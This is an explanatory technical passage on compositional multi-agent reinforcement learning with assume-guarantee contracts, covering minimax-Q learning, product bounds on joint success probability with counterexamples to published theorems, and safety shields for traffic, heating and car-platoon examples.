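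The opponent can now see the agent's action before it replies. Kazemi and colleagues justify this by noting that a controller has to be built physically, and its surroundings may be able to observe or learn how it works. In the traffic grid the advantage is artificial, because the length of the northern queue at a given step doesn't depend on what the centre's light does at that step. Allowing it is still safe because, as Lavaei and colleagues point out, a policy that works against an opponent who sees the agent's choice also works against one who doesn't.

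Making the game turn-based, so that the opponent sees the agent's choice before replying, can lower the value the agent can secure. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, a player who chooses at random can expect 0 against any opponent, while one who has to show a fixed choice first gets −1. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the value of the turn-based game equals the lower value of the simultaneous game, which is the most the agent can secure if the opponent replies to its choice. It is therefore still a lower bound on what the agent would achieve in the simultaneous game.

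### Minimax-Q learning

To solve the local game without knowing the transition probabilities, Kazemi and colleagues use minimax-Q learning. It comes from Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In a turn-based game, the algorithm keeps one estimate for each state and each move available there, for the opponent's states as well as the agent's. After a move $a$ in state $s$ that leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes the estimate to

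$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\, \operatorname{opt}_{a'}\, Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and "opt" stands for the maximum if it is the agent's turn in $s'$ and the minimum if it is the opponent's turn. If the opponent never has a turn, this is ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose that the centre holds its light, and that the current estimate for this move is 0.6. The game passes to the intermediate state, where the opponent can choose between a northern queue of 20 cars, with an estimate of 0.5, and one of 10 cars, with an estimate of 0.8. The reward is 0, the learning rate 0.1 and the discount factor 0.99. The opponent prefers the lower value, so the new estimate is

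$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.99 \times 0.5) = 0.5895.$$

If the algorithm took the maximum here, it would use 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the estimate would rise to 0.6192. It would in effect treat the length of the northern queue as the centre's own choice.

Littman's original version is for games in which both players move simultaneously. It stores an estimate for every pair of actions. At each update, it solves a linear program, a small optimization problem, to find the best random policy. He notes that each learning step therefore takes a lot of computation, and that games with alternating turns don't need the linear program.

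The estimates converge to the true values of the turn-based game under three conditions. The rewards must be bounded, the learner must try every move in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the learner can correct any initial error, however large, and the second ensures that random fluctuations die out. A rate of $1/k$ at the $k$-th update of an estimate meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating. Littman's own experiment used a rate that shrank by a constant factor at every step, from 1 to 0.01 over a million steps. This schedule fails the first condition because the rates would have a finite sum even if training went on forever. The theorem also guarantees convergence only in the limit, and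 gives no bound on the error after any particular number of steps.

Training requires a simulator in which the opponent can put the neighbour into any state the contract allows. Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume unlimited control over the simulation of each component. This kind of training could not be done on real streets, because nobody can set the northern queue to 20 cars on demand.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple game of soccer on a 4 by 5 grid, with two players and five actions each. He trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used Q-learning, and each learner practised either against a player that moved at random or against another learner of its own kind. He then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a "challenger" specifically to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won:

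| Algorithm | Practised against | Random player | Hand-written player | Its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy from two Q-learners had the best record against the random and hand-written players, but it never scored against its challenger. Littman attributes its result against the hand-written player to luck, because the policy happened to find a perfect defence against that opponent. A fully trained minimax-Q policy should break even with any challenger, so Littman concludes from the results of 35 and 37.5 per cent that a million steps were too few.

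The soccer results illustrate why to train a component against the worst case when its neighbours' policies are unknown, but they don't fully apply to the traffic lights. Q-learning did so badly in soccer partly because it finds only fixed policies, and a fixed attack in that game can always be blocked. Kazemi and colleagues' policies are also fixed, but their turn-based values already account for an opponent who knows the agent's choice.

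### The position swap

Kazemi and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, all on a laptop. In the first, two agents start in the middle of the top and bottom rows of a grid three cells wide and four high, and have to swap places without colliding. Each agent's contract is that it will eventually reach its target, assuming it knows the other agent's path. The contract does not assume that the other agent arrives, so it avoids the deadlock in which two robots each wait for the other.

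The bottom agent learns to go left, then up three times, then right. Because the two agents face the same task from opposite sides, Kazemi and colleagues trained only this policy and used the symmetry to obtain the top agent's, which goes right, then down three times, then left. The second policy has to be a half-turn of the first, because with a top-to-bottom mirror image both agents would use the left column and meet there.

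Training took 10 minutes, and policies were tested every 100,000 steps up to 500,000. Both the table version of minimax-Q and a deep version, which replaces the table with a neural network, found the optimal policy. Movement on this grid is deterministic, so a pair of policies either always succeeds or always fails. The initial random policy failed and the final one succeeded.

### Sixteen rooms

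The second task has sixteen rooms in a circle, each with a heater. Every room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps, and must also be between 21 and 22 degrees at some time within them. The next temperature of room $j$ is

$$T^j + 0.45\,(T^{j+1} + T^{j-1} - 2T^j) + 0.045\,(-1 - T^j) + 0.09\,(50 - T^j)\,u^j,$$

where −1 is the temperature outside, 50 is the temperature of the heater, and $u^j$ is the heater setting between 0 and 1. Kazemi and colleagues trained a single policy with the deep version, using three agents, on the assumption that both neighbouring rooms meet the same specification. Because all sixteen rooms are identical, every room could then use this policy. Training took 10 minutes, and a larger circle would not have needed any more.

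They used 1,000 simulated runs to estimate the satisfaction probability, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for policies from successive stages of training. They present the results as learning curves and give no success rates in the text.

The task is easy if the rooms cooperate. Suppose every room starts between 17 and 23 degrees and keeps its heater at about 39.5 per cent of full power. If a room and its neighbours are all within these limits, then by the equation its next temperature is between 17.3 and 22.9 degrees, so by induction all rooms stay within the limits forever. They also approach 21.5 degrees, and each is between 21 and 22 by step 27 at the latest. A constant heater setting therefore satisfies the whole specification, and no learning is necessary.

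The task is impossible for any room that starts below 21 degrees if its neighbours behave as badly as the contract allows. The opponent can hold both neighbours at 17 degrees and bring each of them to 21 once, at different steps, so that both meet their specification. Even at full power, the room can then reach at most 19.2 degrees when both neighbours are at 17, and at most 20.96 when one of them is at 21. Because the room never reaches 21, the value of its local game is 0, unless a coarse model rules out these movements by the neighbours. The simulated success rates measure how well the learned policies work together, so a high rate would be compatible with a proven lower bound of 0.

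### Nine intersections

The third task is the traffic grid, where each agent trains on the assumption that its neighbours also keep to the limit of 20 cars for 100 steps. Kazemi and colleagues again used the deep version and the symmetry of the network. The intersections differ, since a corner has two neighbours and the centre has four, but one trained policy can at least serve all intersections of the same kind. Training took 100 minutes, ten times as long as for either of the other tasks. The researchers again estimated the success rates from 1,000 runs per policy and present them only as curves.

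The convergence theorem for minimax-Q applies to tables of estimates but not to the deep version, which uses a neural network. When the network adjusts its estimate for one state, it also changes its estimates for others, so training may settle on wrong values or never settle. The policies for the rooms and the intersections were trained only with the deep version, so there is no proof that they are close to optimal or that the learned values are correct. The product bound still holds for the exact worst-case values of the trained policies, but those values would have to be computed separately.

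Lavaei and colleagues had kept a proof for similar tasks, a network of rooms and a road network. They divided the continuous range of states into finitely many cells and used minimax-Q on the cells. They can bound the resulting error in advance if they know how much a small change in a component's state or inputs can change its next state. The number of cells grows quickly with the dimension of a component's state, so their method also needs that dimension to be small.

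### The comparison with independent Q-learning

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with independent Q-learning, where all agents learn side by side. Independent Q-learning lacks a convergence proof, and Littman had already pointed out that, in practice, two such learners can lock each other into a mediocre solution that neither improves on alone. He added that other researchers had still used it with remarkable success.

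For the rooms, Kazemi and colleagues show the learning curves of the two methods side by side, for agents that do not communicate. The text gives no numbers for this comparison either, so it cannot be used to claim how much better one method is.

Kazemi and colleagues also didn't test the main advantage of worst-case training, which should appear when a neighbour changes. Independent learners adapt to the neighbours they train with, and may well do better than cautious agents as long as those neighbours stay the same. To test what happens when they change, Kazemi and colleagues could have frozen a trained room and trained new neighbours to push it out of its temperature range while keeping within their own, similar to how Littman trained his challengers.

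### Later work and full temporal logic

Worst-case training can be overly cautious. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less pessimistic contract. Each of two agents assumes that the other satisfies its own specification with at least a given probability, say 95 per cent, and prepares for whichever policy meeting that condition is worst for their joint reward. The method replaces one large linear program with two small ones. In two case studies, it reduced the problem size and computing time by about a factor of ten, with nearly optimal rewards.

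These results depend on much stronger conditions. The transition probabilities must be known, so this is planning rather than learning. Also, neither agent's actions may affect the other's state. Each agent can therefore meet its specification whatever the other does, and the two assumptions cannot lead to harmful circular reasoning. The assumptions only improve the lower bound on the reward. The traffic grid does not meet the second condition, because cars from one queue join the next.

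Klukas and Neary instead criticize earlier contract methods in reinforcement learning for not keeping the full compositional structure of contract theory. Their own contracts include a time limit and a required success probability, and a different agent can take over a contract without changing the others.

Kazemi and colleagues said they would next extend their method to full linear temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually". The automata in their method can express only properties that a finite run can show to be satisfied. They cannot express "the queue clears again and again, forever", because no finite run settles whether that is true. They also cannot express "never more than 20 cars" without a deadline. Adalat and colleagues' method can, because its local obligations come from the safety part of the logic, but that part excludes eventualities without a deadline.

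Algorithms exist that learn policies for the full logic for a single agent, but what can be proved about them is limited. According to *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), two groups showed in 2022 that the full logic is not PAC-learnable. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning means that the learner very probably has a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples known in advance. Under the requirement "never more than 20 cars", for example, a policy that overflows with a probability of one in a billion at every step will eventually fail, so its satisfaction probability is 0, whereas a policy that cannot overflow has a satisfaction probability of 1. No fixed number of samples is enough to tell such policies apart, because the probability of an overflow could always be smaller.

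With a deadline of 100 steps, the same two policies differ by only about one in ten million, so it hardly matters which one the learner picks. Kazemi and colleagues planned to use approximation methods with formal guarantees for the full logic. These methods would have to get around the negative result, for example by assuming a lower limit on all non-zero transition probabilities. No such extension seems to have appeared yet.

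## What do separate success probabilities prove about the whole system?

Kazemi and colleagues state in Theorem 10 that all components succeed together with a probability of at least the product of the values of their local games. In each local game, the component faces the worst neighbour its contract allows. If the centre's game has a value of 0.60 and the northern game 0.90, both queues stay short with a probability of at least 0.54.

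### Why the values multiply

Let $v_n(s_1,s_2,q_1,q_2)$ be the probability that both automata accept within $n$ steps when the agents use the policies from their local games. The theorem says that

$$v_n(s_1,s_2,q_1,q_2)\;\ge\; v^1_n(s_1,q_1,q_2)\; v^2_n(s_2,q_1,q_2)$$

for every number of steps and every starting point. The proof, which only the extended version of the paper contains, is an induction on $n$.

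If both automata have already accepted, all three values are 1. Otherwise, with no steps left, all three are 0. The inequality therefore holds at the start of the induction.

Now suppose it holds for $n$ steps. With one more step to go, $v_{n+1}$ is the average of $v_n$ over the possible next states, so

$$v_{n+1}(s_1,s_2,q_1,q_2)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,v^1_n(\bar s_1,\bar q_1,\bar q_2)\;v^2_n(\bar s_2,\bar q_1,\bar q_2)\,\big].$$

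The present labels determine the next automaton states, so only $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ are random. If these two are independent given the present states and actions, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\sum_{\bar s_1} P_1(\bar s_1\mid s_1,a_1,s_2)\,v^1_n(\bar s_1,\bar q_1,\bar q_2)\;\cdot\;\sum_{\bar s_2} P_2(\bar s_2\mid s_2,a_2,s_1)\,v^2_n(\bar s_2,\bar q_1,\bar q_2).$$

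The first sum still depends on the exact northern queue, which the centre cannot observe. But the centre observes the label, and its policy chooses the action with the best worst case for that label. The sum is therefore at least this worst case, which is at least the worst case over all permitted labels, $v^1_{n+1}$. The same argument shows that the second sum is at least $v^2_{n+1}$, which completes the induction.

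For a trained policy that is not optimal, the same proof works with the policy's own actions in place of the maximum.

### When a neighbour has already failed

The published proof does not cover the case in which the real northern queue reaches 25 cars. The opponent in the centre's game can choose only labels that the northern automaton permits, so the game leaves this situation out. The centre's local value may still be 0.60, although the true probability of success may be much lower.

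The product is still correct. The northern automaton has no transition for "more than 20", so it can never accept, and the northern factor is 0. Each component's violation makes its own factor 0, so the other components' factors don't need to include it.

This depends on how the designer writes the automaton. If it had a permanent *overflowed* state instead of a missing transition, the opponent could choose "more than 20". The northern automaton would then never accept, and the centre's value would fall to 0.

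### One coin for two components

To split the average, the proof needs the randomness within a single step to be independent across components, given the joint state and the actions. Kazemi and colleagues do not list this as a separate assumption, but their proof implicitly uses it by multiplying the components' transition probabilities. The queues may still be strongly correlated, because cars drive from one to the next.

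Multiplying the separate success probabilities can overstate the chance that both components succeed when the same random event affects both. Suppose one fair coin toss decides both outcomes. Heads makes the first component succeed and the second fail, and tails does the reverse. Each succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever its neighbour does, so the product is 1/4, but they never both succeed. On the traffic grid, the coin toss could represent which of two intersections receives all the traffic from a stadium car park and becomes congested.

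A designer can restore independence by making the coin a component. The coin lands at one step, and the other two components read its state at the next. Given the joint state, which now includes the coin, those two components share no randomness. But the coin is part of their surroundings, so in each local game the opponent chooses how it lands. Both local values drop to 0, and the bound is correct again.

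Success probabilities can sometimes be multiplied without assuming independence. Klukas and Neary run one subtask at a time while all other agents idle without interfering. They define a subtask's success probability as the lowest over all the states in which it may begin. This minimum holds whatever happened earlier, so a fixed sequence of subtasks succeeds with probability at least equal to the product of their minimums. The argument relies on the subtasks running in order, so it does not cover components that run simultaneously.

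### How the bound weakens with size

In a larger network, the bound has one factor per component. The table gives the product for components with equal values, alongside another bound, which subtracts the sum of the failure probabilities from 1:

| Components | Value of each | Product | 1 minus sum of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.440 | 0.200 |
| 16 | 0.9968 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
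| 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 0 |

A success probability of 0.95 for each of sixteen rooms proves only that the whole system succeeds at least 44 per cent of the time. For the proven figure to be 95 per cent, each room needs a success probability of $0.95^{1/16}\approx 0.9968$, which allows it to fail in about one run in 312. In general, if the whole system may fail with a small probability $\delta$, each of $N$ components may fail with a probability of only about $\delta/N$.

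The requirement is even stricter for long tasks. For nine intersections to stay clear for 100 steps with a proven probability of 95 per cent, each needs a value of 0.9943. If the risk is the same at every step, the probability that a queue overflows at each one must be at most about 1 in 17,500 per step.

The product of the components' success probabilities is exactly the probability that they all succeed if the components do not affect each other and their noise is independent. For example, if nine unconnected intersections each succeed 99 per cent of the time, all nine succeed together 91.4 per cent of the time. So no general lower bound based on the nine values alone can be higher than their product.

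### Adding up the failures

The bound in the last column applies to safety properties, including tasks with a deadline. It follows from considering which component fails first. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the maximum probability that component $i$ breaks its promise while its neighbours keep theirs. This equals 1 minus the component's local value.

As in the induction over time, we consider the first step at which any component breaks its promise. If several components break their promises at that step, we pick the one with the lowest number. Its neighbours kept their promises at every earlier step.

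Now compare the real system with component $i$'s local game. Let the opponent copy the real neighbours for as long as they keep their promises, and make any permitted moves after that. If component $i$ fails first in the real system, it also fails in this game, because its state depends only on what its neighbours did at earlier steps. It therefore fails first with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_i$. Every failed run has exactly one such component, so

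$$\mathbb{P}(\text{all promises hold})\;\ge\;1-\sum_i \varepsilon_i.$$

This bound is never better than the product, but it holds without independent noise. The opponent moves after seeing the component's new state, so it can imitate neighbours whose noise is correlated with the component's. For the shared coin, the sum gives $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, which is the true probability.

When failure probabilities are small, the two bounds are almost equal. Proving a 95 per cent success probability for sixteen rooms requires 0.996875 per room with the sum, instead of 0.9968 with the product. This slightly stricter requirement is worth accepting if the components may share a power supply or be exposed to the same weather, because the sum does not assume independence.

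### Fixed runs and neighbours that react

Kazemi and colleagues also interpret the product in terms of assumptions and guarantees. In their Theorem 11, they find the lowest probability (strictly, the infimum) that each component succeeds given its neighbour's run, over all runs that satisfy the neighbour's specification. They claim that the product of these two values is a lower bound on the probability that both components succeed by the deadline.

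The following counterexamples do not come from a published source, but they are short enough to check by hand.

At the first step, each component flips a private fair coin and records the result in its state. At the second step, the first component succeeds if the coins match, and the second succeeds if they differ. Neither component has a choice of action, and the coin flips are independent.

The first component succeeds when the two components' coins match, and the second succeeds when they differ. For any fixed run of the second component, including one in which its coin shows heads and it succeeds, the first component's coin matches with probability 1/2. Likewise, for any fixed run of the first component, the second component's coin differs with probability 1/2. Theorem 11 therefore gives a lower bound of 1/4 on the probability that both succeed. But the coins cannot both match and differ,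 so the true probability is 0.

Theorem 10 still holds in this example. In its recursion, the opponent chooses the neighbour's state after seeing the component's own coin. If that coin is heads, the opponent chooses tails in the first game and heads in the second. Both games have value 0, so the bound is also 0.

The proof of Theorem 11 wrongly equates the recursion with a minimum over fixed runs. In a fixed run, all the neighbour's states are set before the component's coin lands, but in the recursion the opponent chooses each state in turn and can respond to the coin. This matters for traffic because cars from the centre reach the northern intersection and change its queue.

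If the formula is instead read as an ordinary conditional probability in the composed system, it can overstate the probability that both components succeed. In the example, if the coins differ and the second component succeeds, the first has certainly failed, so this reading gives a bound of 0. But suppose each component succeeds exactly when both coins show heads. If one succeeds, so does the other, so both factors are 1 and the bound is 1, although the probability that both succeed is only 1/4.

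Fixed runs are enough if influence goes only one way. On a one-way street, events in the east cannot affect the western run, so the eastern agent succeeds with at least its minimum probability alongside every successful western run. Averaging over these runs gives the product bound. Fixed runs are also enough if the component and its policy are deterministic, as in the position-swap task, because the neighbour can then predict everything it might react to.

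Lavaei and colleagues had already stated a product bound in a form that avoids the problem. They take the minimum over the opponent's policies, which determine its moves based on the current state, so the opponent can react.

### What changes without a deadline

Corollary 12 in Kazemi and colleagues' paper extends Theorem 11 to the limit of infinitely many steps and to the best policies. The matching-coins example also contradicts the corollary, because the agents have no actions and nothing changes after the second step.

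The two robots that wait for each other show a separate problem. A waiting robot enters its goal in response to any fixed run in which the other robot eventually enters, so its factor is 1. Waiting is therefore an optimal policy by the corollary's local measure, although both robots get stuck if both wait. This does not yet contradict the inequality, which compares the product with the best joint policy, because the robots could both enter without waiting.

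The product of the two factors in the corollary can exceed the probability that both robots succeed if the waiting is built into the corridor. Suppose each robot has a gate in front of its goal, and each gate is open at the start with probability 0.1, independently of the other. A closed gate opens only after the other robot has reached its goal, and both robots walk through as soon as they can. Both factors are still 1, but the robots get through only if at least one gate starts open, which has probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

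The error is in taking the limit. With a deadline of $n$ steps, the other robot's worst successful run is one where it reaches its goal at exactly step $n$, too late to open the first robot's gate in time. Each factor is therefore 0.1 however large $n$ is, and the product of 0.01 is a correct bound. Over infinite runs without a deadline, no arrival is too late, so the factor is 1.

In the recursion, the opponent may also stay outside its goal forever, so the two automata never both accept and Theorem 10 gives a bound of 0, which is correct but useless. The bound is 0 even for two robots in separate buildings that are each certain to arrive. A coarse model of the neighbour doesn't help. If the real robot can stay outside for another step, the model must contain a loop that allows this, and no rule prevents the opponent from repeating it forever.

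The unnecessary zeros disappear if a component's local value is 1 as soon as its own automaton accepts, whatever its neighbour's automaton has done. With no steps left, the product of the local values is still 1 exactly when both automata have accepted, and the rest of the induction works as before. The bound is now 1 for the robots in separate buildings, 0.01 for the robots with gates, and still 0 for the two that wait for each other. Kazemi and colleagues do not make this change.

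The two published versions of the paper state Theorems 10, 11 and 13 identically. In Corollary 12, the extended version appears to maximize the first factor over both policies, while Kazemi and colleagues maximize it over only the first agent's policy in the conference proceedings. This difference has no effect because the second agent's policy does not appear in that factor. The same counterexamples apply to both versions.

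No correction seems to have appeared. As of February 2026, Kazemi and colleagues had not revised the extended version they posted in December 2023, and the conference's record of their paper has no correction notice.

### The bound without communication

Theorem 13 covers agents that see only their own component, and the neighbouring component may be in states that violate its own specification. The product of the two worst-case success probabilities is again a lower bound on the whole system's success probability. Each factor is the probability that one component meets its own specification, and neither depends on any assumption about the neighbour's behaviour. In contract notation, the assumption is ⊤ (true), so circular reasoning cannot arise.

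The formula takes the minimum over a single neighbour state, but it must be read as letting the neighbour choose a new state at every step and react to the component. Otherwise the matching coins would be a counterexample to this theorem too. Neither version of the paper gives a proof, but under this stronger reading the induction for Theorem 10 also works here, if each local value counts only the component's own acceptance and the agent chooses its action without seeing a label.

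Limited communication can lower the bound when the values come from the original recursion. For the two robots in separate buildings, the bound is 0 with communication and 1 without it. The theorem's claim that communication never worsens the bound is true of the formula in Corollary 12, which covers more policies and fewer neighbour runs when there is communication, but that formula is not always a valid bound. Communication can't lower the bound if the automata include deadlines, or if each local value counts only the component's own acceptance.

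### Why measured success can be much higher

A simulation tests a component alongside neighbours that are also trying to succeed. The local game replaces those neighbours with an opponent that can do anything the contract allows, including jumping suddenly between queue lengths that share a label. Each component's game assumes the worst case for that component, even if no single run of the system could be the worst case for all of them.

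Lavaei and colleagues report enough numbers to separate these losses from others. They trained controllers for a ring of 20 rooms, which had to stay between 17 and 18 degrees for 45 minutes, and for a ring of seven road cells, which had to hold fewer than 20 vehicles each for 36 seconds. They then computed each trained controller's exact value against an optimal opponent. For the error from dividing the states into cells, they subtracted

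$$\tfrac12\big[(1+\varepsilon)^N-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big]\approx N\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error for one component, 0.0048 for the rooms and 0.0066 for the road. The products and allowances in the table follow from these figures:

| | 20 rooms | 7 road cells |
|---|---|---|
| Local value | 0.999943 | 0.996837 |
| Product of local values | 0.9989 | 0.9781 |
| Allowance for dividing states into cells | 0.0963 | 0.0460 |
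| Proven bound | 0.9026 | 0.9321 |
| Success rate in a million simulated runs | 0.9989 | 0.999999 |

For the rooms, the product of the separate values is almost identical to the measured rate, and the allowance accounts for nearly the whole gap. Multiplying the values therefore adds almost no conservatism in this example, although Lavaei and colleagues attribute the conservatism of their method to it.

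On the road, the allowance accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Although the remaining third is a small difference in success rates, the failure rates differ greatly. The product allows a failure in about one run in 46, while the simulated rate is about one in a million. Real neighbouring cells presumably keep their own traffic low, whereas the opponent sends as much as it can.

The road example also shows why the product has to use worst-case values. Lavaei and colleagues also estimated the local value from a million samples and got 0.9989, whereas the exact value is 0.9968. The 95 per cent confidence interval excludes the exact value, so the opponent in those samples was probably not the strongest one. Using the sampled value would give a system-level bound of 0.946, which is higher than the exact values justify.

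Kazemi and colleagues report no local game values, so their trained policies have no numerical bound. The extended version plots a separate success rate for each of the nine intersections. Multiplying these rates would not give a lower bound on the joint success rate, because the researchers measured them while the neighbouring intersections ran their trained policies, and the failures may be correlated. Adding up the failure rates would give an upper bound on how often at least one intersection fails under these policies, apart from sampling error, but the bound would not cover a neighbour that later switches to another policy allowed by the contract.

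## How can contracts keep agents safe while they learn?

The product bound still allows each component to fail occasionally, and it applies only to trained policies. While an agent is learning, it tries bad actions. Designers who have a model of the system can prevent both problems with a shield, which blocks every action that could make an accident unavoidable. With a shield, even an untrained agent that picks randomly among the allowed actions stays safe.

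*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares agents that trained with a shield to agents that received one only after training. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent that trained with the shield did better, with an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the agent that got it afterwards. An agent that trains without the shield may learn a plan that the shield later keeps interrupting.

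### How to compute a shield

Keeping an agent safe requires forbidding actions that make a later accident unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and then it moves forward at the new speed. It must always stay at least one cell from the wall. At speed 3 and distance 3, braking takes it to speed 2 and distance 1. It is still one cell from the wall, but it will hit the wall at the next step even if it brakes again.

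The computation finds such states by working backwards. Let $\varphi$ be the set of states without an accident. Then

$$W_0=\varphi,\qquad W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action leads only to states in } W_k\,\}.$$

The first round removes distance 1 at speed 2, and distances 1 and 2 at speed 3, because the car would hit the wall even if it braked. The second round removes distance 3 at speed 3, because braking there leads to a state removed in the first round. The third round removes nothing, so the computation stops. The car needs a distance of at least 4 at speed 3, at least 2 at speed 2, and at least 1 at lower speeds.

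If there are finitely many states, the rounds always end at some set $W$. In each state in $W$, the shield allows every action whose possible next states all lie in $W$. At speed 2 and distance 3, the car has to brake, although holding its speed would not cause an accident at the next step. At speed 2 and distance 4, it can brake or hold its speed. This shield is the most permissive one, since it forbids an action only if an accident might become unavoidable.

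The computation considers which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. Safety is therefore certain if the model is right. But an outcome with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as a common one, so if a gust of wind could push the car forward by any distance, $W$ would be empty. A shield also enforces only safety. It would let the car stay still forever, so the reward has to give the agent a reason to drive.

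### The cost of each extra variable

If a system has $k$ variables with $m$ values each, the computation has to cover $m^k$ states. The example with the car and the wall has two variables. A line of ten cars has ten speeds and nine gaps, and even with only ten values each, these 19 variables give $10^{19}$ states.

Real positions and speeds are continuous, so designers first divide their ranges into cells. In *Uppaal Coshy*, a tool that computes shields automatically, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) used 1.43 million cells (1,300 × 550 × 2) for a ball that a player has to keep bouncing, and the computation took 218 seconds. Describing the ball by its energy instead of its height reduced the grid to 1,300 cells and the time to 5 seconds, but such a shortcut requires some insight into the system. In the 2023 car-following task, halving the width of the cells raised their number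 about eightfold, from 190,000 to 1.5 million, as expected with three variables. The coarser grid was not good enough because the computation classed the starting state as unsafe on it.

Working out which cells can follow which is also hard in continuous systems. Both tools simulate the system from sample points in each cell and record where it goes, so they may miss a transition and allow an unsafe action. On one grid for the bouncing ball, an agent acting at random had an accident despite its shield with two sample points per variable, but none in a million episodes with four. On a finer grid, sampling took 19 minutes and a rigorous method took 41 hours.

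Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (AAMAS 2025) tested their multi-agent method on systems with discretised states. Their proofs apply to a finite model with known transitions, so they hold for a real road or factory only if the model includes everything that can happen there.

### Shields for agents that see only part of the system

A single shield for the whole system would also need the state of every component while the system runs. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling instead give each agent a *local shield* over the variables it observes. Together, the local shields form a *distributed shield*, which allows a joint action if each local shield allows its agent's part of the action.

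They use a system of two bits to show what can go wrong. Each agent sees and controls one bit. Both bits start at 0, and in a single step each agent either leaves its bit at 0 or sets it to 1. Only the state (1,1) is unsafe.

If a local observation counts as safe whenever it occurs in some safe global state, the shields can let the system reach an unsafe state. For the first agent, 0 occurs in the safe state (0,0) and 1 occurs in the safe state (1,0), so both would count as safe. The same goes for the second agent. Both shields would then allow their agents to choose 1, and the system could reach the unsafe state (1,1).

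A local observation must therefore count as safe only if every global state that matches it is safe. Writing $\mathrm{obs}_i(s)$ for what agent $i$ observes in state $s$, the set of safe observations is

$$\overline{\mathrm{obs}}_i(\varphi)=\{\,o:\ \text{every } s \text{ with } \mathrm{obs}_i(s)=o \text{ is in } \varphi\,\}.$$

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call this the restricted projection. The observation 1 matches (1,1), so it counts as unsafe, and both agents have to stay at 0. This keeps the system safe, but it also rules out (1,0) and (0,1), which are harmless.

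Other methods start with a shield for the whole system and divide it among the agents. Adalat and colleagues describe one by Melcer and colleagues, which begins with one safe joint action for each situation and allows an agent more actions as long as every resulting combination stays safe and the agents can still track the shield's state. In the two-bit system, it could leave the first agent free and hold the second at 0. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes local shields that track which states of the global shield are consistent with the agent's observations. They can rule out some global states that match the current observation but cannot have occurred. Both methods need the global shield first, and computing it still takes an exponential amount of computation.

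The two agents can also agree beforehand on a contract that sets who is responsible. If the first agent guarantees that its bit stays at 0, the second doesn't have to guarantee anything and can choose freely. The agents then don't need to communicate while they run.

### The platoon

In the main example, ten cars drive in a line, known as a platoon. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and an agent controls each of the other nine. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

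No local shield exists for the obvious local property, that the gap ahead of an agent stays within these limits. A car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and if the collision disables both cars, the car in front of them can drive away until the gap exceeds 200 metres. The agent doesn't see the car behind, so whatever it observes, a collision might be about to happen. The computation therefore removes every state.

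Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling solve this with the ordered rule, in which each agent relies only on the promises of agents before it. In a line of cars numbered from the back, car 1 has nothing behind it, so it can promise to keep the gap ahead of it within the limits without relying on another car's promise. Its shield must handle any movement of car 2 that the model allows. Car 2 makes the same promise about the gap ahead of it and assumes that car 1 keeps its promise, which rules out a collision from behind. Car 3 relies on car 2 in the same way, and so on to the ninth car.

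In this example, the local promises are the parts of the global requirement. In general, a designer has to find them, a task that Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call "an art". They supplied all the promises by hand.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\varphi_i$ be the set of global states in which agent $i$'s promise holds. Let $R_i$ be the whole system with its joint actions restricted by the most permissive shield for all earlier promises, $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_{i-1}$. The first agent has no earlier promises to rely on, so $R_1$ is the unrestricted system.

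The theorem has two conditions:

- In $R_i$, as seen through agent $i$'s observations, its local shield keeps every run within $\overline{\mathrm{obs}}_i(\varphi_i)$. This must be true for every agent.
- The combined shield always leaves at least one joint action available.

Every run under the combined shield then satisfies all the promises.

The proof adds one agent at a time. Suppose that the first $i-1$ local shields together enforce the promises $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_{i-1}$. By the second condition, these shields never run out of actions, so they can enforce the promises forever. This means that no action they allow makes a violation unavoidable, so the most permissive shield for the same promises also allows every one of these actions. Every run under the first $i-1$ shields is therefore also a run of $R_i$.

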